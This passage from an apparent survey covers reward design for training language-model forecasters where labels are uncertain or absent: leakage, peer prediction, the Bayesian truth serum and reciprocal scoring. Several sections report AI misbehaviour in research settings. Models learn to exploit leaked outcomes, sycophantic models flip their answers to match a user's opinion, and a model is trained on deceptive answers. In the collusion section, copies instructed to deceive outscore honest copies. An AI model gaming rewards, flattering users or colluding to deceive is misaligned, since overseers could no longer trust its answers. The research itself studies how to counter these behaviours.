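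Discarding uncertain cases can also distort the labels, because it selects which outcomes the model sees. If 30% of events happen, and the resolver confidently settles 90% of the questions about those events but only 60% of the questions about events that don't happen, then the answer is yes for 39% of the remaining questions instead of 30%. A developer can measure such errors by having people carefully check a random sample of questions, including some that were discarded.

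### Later information in the training questions

Training on past events works only if the model has no access to the outcome when it predicts. Xu and colleagues distinguish feature leakage, in which the evidence given to the model contains later information, from parametric leakage, in which the model already learned the outcome during its original training.

Even a little leakage can distort a comparison. If a model has a Brier score of 0.190 on ordinary questions and a perfect score on the 5% whose answers leak, its average falls to about 0.181. That improvement is several times the 0.002 by which Afifi and colleagues' model beat Claude Opus 4.5. Leakage in training does more lasting damage, because the model gets its highest rewards for finding the leaked answer, a skill that is useless for real forecasts.

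Search engines are a common source of leaked information about outcomes, since a search limited to old pages can return pages that were updated later. Lee and colleagues describe a benchmark that avoids live searches by storing about 20,000 earlier documents for each question. Levy used dated Wikipedia articles, which were safer than live search but slowed training. Turtel and colleagues excluded news articles with missing or ambiguous dates.

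A question written after an event can reveal the outcome. Someone who reads that a minister resigned in March may write, "Will the minister resign by April?" Few people would have thought to ask that in January. A model trained on many such questions could learn that surprising questions usually resolve yes. Turtel and colleagues guarded against this by generating each question only from articles published before the forecast date.

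Parametric leakage is harder to rule out. Turtel and colleagues state that all their training events resolved after Qwen3-32B's training data ended. The forecast dates ran from July 2024 to January 2025, and the model's developer released it in April 2025, so the claim holds only if the training data ended well before the release. The untrained model's poor Brier score on later Metaculus questions suggests that it had memorized few of those answers.

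Training only on events that a model doesn't already remember leaves much less data, all of it from a short period. Developers could use an older model, but it would be less capable and know less about recent events. Lee and colleagues suggest training on past facts that models recall poorly, such as which of two quantities was larger. They also suggest using invented alternatives to real events, which a model would have to reason about.

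### Rewarding lucky reasoning

An accurate, well-chosen outcome can still reward a bad argument. If a model uses a nonsensical argument to forecast a 95% chance that a fair coin lands heads, it will score better than the correct forecast of 50% whenever the coin lands heads, which is half the time. Turtel and colleagues' training adjusts the probability of every word in the model's reasoning according to the final score, so in those cases it reinforces the bad argument as well as the forecast.

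Lee and colleagues worry that yes-or-no questions make it especially easy for a model to earn rewards without searching or reasoning properly. They regard forecasts close to 0% or 100% as a likely sign of this. In Levy's experiment with random labels, two runs used different coin tosses. One model did nearly as well as a model trained on true answers, and the other did little better than a model rewarded only for format.

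Luck, like other noise in single outcomes, should matter less as the number of questions grows. But it can still mislead a model that sees the same question repeatedly, because the model can learn an explanation that fits that one result. This can also happen when many questions are affected by the same luck. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict economic indicators during a boom and may do badly in a recession.

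Luck shared across questions can greatly reduce the value of a large training set. *Future-as-Label*'s 5,120 training questions came from seven months of forecasts. If the surprises in their outcomes had a pairwise correlation of, say, 0.01, they would be worth about 98 independent questions. The test questions began two days after the training period ended, so a model could do well on them by learning patterns that hold only for a while. Testing on a much later period would be more informative.

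Rewarding the reasoning as well as the result might help. Lee and colleagues propose extra rewards for consistent reasoning and for correct answers to related questions, such as whether a test flight before the launch will succeed. Related questions that have their own outcomes add independent evidence. But a consistency grade is a judge's opinion, and a model could learn to write consistent arguments that are wrong.

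## Rewarding truthful answers when no outcome will arrive

Some questions resolve too late to help with training, and others never resolve. Nobody will know how many people pandemics kill over the next century until the century ends, and nobody can observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 under a policy that the government didn't adopt. If a market exists for a distant event, a developer can use the market's later prices as labels. Otherwise the developer has only people's answers and needs a way to reward honest ones without knowing which are right.

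### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose two reviewers separately check programs for a hidden flaw, and nobody will establish which programs had one. One program in five is flawed. Each reviewer finds a flaw in 60% of the flawed programs and, by mistake, in 10% of the sound ones. When one reviewer finds a flaw, the program has a 60% chance of being flawed, so the chance that the other reviewer also finds one is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%. When one reviewer finds nothing, the chance that the other finds a flaw is 15%.

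If the developer pays each reviewer $1 when their reports match, a reviewer who finds a flaw expects 40 cents for reporting it and 60 cents for reporting "no flaw", even if the other reviewer is honest. So both learn to report "no flaw" every time. Their reports always match, and the developer pays in full for reports that contain no information. This is an extreme case of the herding that occurs when forecasters are rewarded for matching others.

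### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed an alternative in 2005, called peer prediction. As *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) describes it, the mechanism rewards a report for how well it predicts another person's report, as measured by a proper scoring rule. In the example, it works like this:

1. The developer works out how likely the second reviewer is to report a flaw after each possible report from the first. The answers are 40% after "flaw" and 15% after "no flaw".
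2. The first reviewer submits a report, and the developer converts it into the matching forecast, 40% or 15%.
3. The developer scores that forecast against the second reviewer's report, here with the Brier score.

The table shows the first reviewer's expected loss if the second reviewer is honest.

| What the reviewer found | Loss for reporting "flaw" | Loss for reporting "no flaw" |
|---|---|---|
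| A flaw | 0.240 | 0.303 |
| No flaw | 0.190 | 0.128 |

Honest reporting is now the better choice in both rows. A reviewer who reports a flaw no longer has to match the other reviewer, because the report counts only as a 40% forecast.

The mechanism makes demanding assumptions. The developer must know the 40% and the 15%, the reviewers must share those beliefs, and each reviewer's finding must change what they expect the other to report.

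Even then, honesty is only one of the equilibria. If the second reviewer always reports "no flaw", the first loses 0.0225 by doing the same and 0.16 by reporting a flaw, so neither has a reason to change. Honest reviewers lose 0.15 on average, so both do better by always reporting "no flaw", even though those reports are uninformative.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Prelec had published a mechanism, the Bayesian truth serum, that doesn't require the developer to know people's beliefs in advance. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score has two parts:

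ln(actual share of your answer / predicted share of your answer) + Σ actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share)

The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The second part is a sum over all possible answers. It is a version of the logarithmic score, so it rewards honest predictions.

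Honest answers score well because people reasonably treat their own view as evidence about other people's. A reviewer who finds a flaw predicts that 40% of the others will find one, while those who find nothing predict 15%. The reviewer who found the flaw therefore expects "flaw" to be a more common answer than the group predicts on average. In a large, honest group, that reviewer's expected score on the first part is 0.28 for reporting the flaw and −0.29 for hiding it. A reviewer who finds nothing expects 0.03 for an honest report and −0.37 for inventing a flaw.

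The guarantee still requires a large group whose members share the same background beliefs and expect one another to be honest. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) proves that members of a large group cannot raise the first part of their expected score by all adopting the same rule for misreporting. But they can do as well as honest members if everyone swaps "yes" and "no". A group that unanimously gives one answer, and predicts that it will, scores zero. When the two parts have equal weight, any group's scores add up to zero, so an honest group scores no more in total than one that always reports "no flaw".

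### The surprisingly popular answer

The same comparison can be used to select an answer as well as to reward one. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Its main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

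Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, illustrate the method with invented numbers. Suppose 80% of people answer yes and predict that 95% will agree with them. The other 20% know about Harrisburg, answer no, and predict that 80% will say yes, because they expect the common mistake. The average prediction for yes is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 92%

Only 80% say yes, so yes is less popular than predicted. The answer no gets 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. The first part of the truth serum score would be 1.11 for answering no and −0.14 for answering yes. A payment for matching a random person's answer would instead have favored yes by four to one.

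To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds. In the actual world, Philadelphia isn't the capital, and 60% of people say it is. In the other, it is the capital, and 90% say so. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the share fall between 60% and 90%. The actual share, 60%, is below nearly every prediction, which shows that Philadelphia isn't the capital.

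Asking people how confident they are cannot replace asking for their predictions. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary questions that produce identical votes and identical confidence but have different correct answers:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
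| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

The researchers tested the method on 490 items: questions about state capitals and general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the items with confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

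The improvement was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even vote, so their predictions rarely overturned the majority.

In the art results, the surprisingly popular method corrects for evidence that every voter takes into account, namely that expensive art is rare. An art professional had about a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals recognized this only 10% of the time. The method classified a work as expensive once about 25% of the votes were for "expensive".

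The method fails when nobody knows the answer, or when those who do can't predict other people's mistakes. It also finds only the answer that the available evidence best supports, so Prelec and colleagues suggest asking what is more likely "given current evidence". The method can also select a false belief if people underestimate how common it is. Suppose 10% of people believe a conspiracy theory and predict that 15% share their view, while everyone else predicts 5%. The average prediction is 6%, which is below the actual 10%, so the theory is surprisingly popular.

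Someone who wants an answer to win can also submit a dishonestly low prediction of its popularity. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues recommend paying people according to their Bayesian truth serum scores.

### Reciprocal scoring

A simpler alternative is to have forecasters predict what other good forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues recruit people with strong records on resolved questions, split them into two separate teams, and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. They hope that the best way to predict a careful forecaster's answer is to research the question carefully.

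The design can also reward laziness. In an example from the paper, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and earn a prize only if they all agree. It is an equilibrium for them all to say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. But 500 million is the only equilibrium if the others know that one forecaster always does the serious modeling and expect such modeling to lead everyone to the same number.

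Forecasters might also ignore evidence that they think the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But if the fact is obscure and each person has only a 1% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is about 61%. Anyone who does find it also has to persuade teammates before the team's median moves much.

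To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices for June 30. They told one group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the outcomes, and another that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. The table gives median errors relative to the control group's average, and lower is better.

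| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error of the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as outcome scoring on the central forecasts and slightly worse on the full range. Both scoring groups clearly beat the control group.

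This is good evidence that people will work to predict a skilled panel, but the superforecasters were competing to be accurate about outcomes less than a month away. On a question that never resolves, each team can only predict the other team. In a second study, two teams of a dozen forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Karger and colleagues report that the forecasts converged and that the resulting recommendations held up in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, since the forecasters were competing to match each other.

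The method can reproduce herding. In Karger and colleagues' theoretical model, forecasters who care partly about the truth and partly about matching the average each report an honest estimate, but the model assumes that they start with no shared information. If they share a public report, the reward has the same form as in Morris and Shin's model, and forecasters give their private evidence too little weight. A larger prize encourages more research but also increases the share of the reward that depends on matching.

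Keeping the teams apart prevents them from copying each other's forecasts, but not from making the same error. Experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts of AI's progress on FrontierMath, and both groups' forecasts for 2027 were far too low. If each group had been scored on predicting the other's forecasts, both would have scored well. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios, where such an error could go unnoticed for decades.

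### Language models as the crowd

A language model can easily supply a crowd of answers by responding to the same question many times. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) explored whether the surprisingly popular principle could help a model avoid popular misconceptions, such as the belief that the Bible calls the forbidden fruit an apple. It cautioned that the theory does not apply directly, because a model is very different from a crowd of people.

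Experiments by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues support that caution. The researchers asked five open models 335 yes-or-no questions, with 25 answers per question at each of two randomness settings. They also had the models predict what percentage of language models would say yes. Neither the surprisingly popular answer nor the majority vote was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On 100 questions about events after the models' training, no method did better than chance.

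The method needs a minority that knows the truth and expects to be outvoted, and there was rarely one among these models. They were better at predicting one another's answers than at identifying correct ones. Their answers were correlated, by up to 0.35, even when they had to choose A, B, C or D in response to random characters.

The paper's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, are less clear. According to the main text, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time, but according to an appendix, the method produced large gains. The results for individual models fit the main text better, since the method was right only 8% to 29% of the time for four of them. However, there were only 35 questions.

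### Training against sycophancy without labels

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum as a reward for reinforcement learning. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 true-or-false questions, each accompanied by a user's opinion. The model answered each question 64 times, each time also predicting what percentage of people would answer "true". The 64 answers served as the crowd, and GRPO reinforced the higher-scoring ones.

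Before training, the model changed its answer on 23% of the 100 test questions when the user stated an opinion. After training, it changed its answer on 4%, and its accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. The table compares these results with those from other training signals, in percentage points.

| Training signal | Change in answers that flipped | Change in accuracy with a user's opinion |
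|---|---|---|
| Truth serum, both parts | −19 | +13 |
| Truth serum, first part only | +24 | −29 |
| Truth serum, second part only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers, as a reward | −18 | +17 |
| Correct answers, as examples to imitate | −23 | +22 |

The truth serum came close to the methods that used correct answers, although training on examples took about one eightieth as much computation. Training with only the first part of the score failed, because nothing kept the model's predictions accurate. After training, the model gave the same answer whether or not the user stated an opinion, provided the prompt also asked for a prediction, as it had during training. When the prompt asked only for the answer, as it did for the figures in the table, the user's opinion changed the model's answers more often than before.

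The success of the second part is harder to explain, since that part rewards predictions rather than answers. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have helped by telling the model that surprisingly common answers would earn rewards. Of four other models, only Phi-3-mini became significantly less sycophantic on these questions, and the researchers had used correct answers to choose which version of it to keep.

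Even when the method works, it rewards a model for reporting its own belief, which may be false. The reward can remove the user's influence on an answer, but it gives the model no new evidence about the question. If nearly all 64 attempts reflect the same misconception, the method has no informed minority to reward.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to longer written answers. A language model called the expert estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another model's answer to the same question. The second model's reward is

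ln(probability after reading / probability before reading)

In the earlier example, a report of a flaw raises from 20% to 40% the chance that the other reviewer reports one. The report earns ln 2, or about 0.69, if the other reviewer also reports a flaw and −0.29 if not. A reviewer who reports "no flaw" every time earns nothing, because the report doesn't change the prediction.

The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. The same training had little effect on ordinary models, so it probably restored knowledge that the deceptive training had suppressed rather than adding new knowledge.

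Weak experts did surprisingly well in other tests. With a 500-million-parameter model as the expert, peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, compared with −0.02 when the same model judged answers directly. With a 7-billion-parameter model, peer prediction did worse, at −0.16 compared with 0.24 for direct judging. A developer with a capable, trustworthy judge would therefore do better to have it judge answers directly.

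The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across mathematics topics, but close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is a serious weakness, because questions without a checkable answer are probably less like mathematics.

### Collusion and shared errors

Qiu and colleagues also varied how many of four copies of a model they instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher when there was one deceiver, but deceivers scored higher when there were two or three. With a smaller expert, honest copies still scored higher in some of these cases. The paper's theorems cover a single participant deciding to deceive, not several doing so together.

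Models can defeat these mechanisms without any plan to deceive, simply by making the same mistakes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, had three models judge whether another model's answers were correct, and rewarded each judge using a score designed to discourage empty agreement. For each pair of judges, the researchers count four cases: both say "correct", both say "incorrect", and the two kinds of disagreement. The score for a batch of answers is

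both "correct" × both "incorrect" − one kind of disagreement × the other

If the counts are 8, 7, 2 and 3, the score is 8 × 7 − 2 × 3 = 50. If one judge always says "correct", the score is zero, no matter how often the two judges agree. The payment is the product of the scores from two separate batches.

Adjusting the judges' answers to earn higher rewards, without retraining the models, raised the accuracy of their majority vote on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to 70.7%, compared with 60.0% for the best competing method. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 18.1% for the best competing method. Both GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

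The theory assumes that, given the truth, the judges err independently. Chen and colleagues justify this by noting that the models run separately, but models that run separately can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Two of the three judges came from DeepSeek, and one of those two and the third judge were both built on Qwen models.

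In the earlier example, four annotators share a misreading and an expert is usually right. Over many items, if the true answer is yes for half of them, each misled annotator would earn about five times as much as the expert. An expert who recognized the shared misreading could earn more by adopting it.

Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert model by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers. These tests can expose a mechanism that rewards wrong answers, provided the models make similar errors on questions nobody can check.
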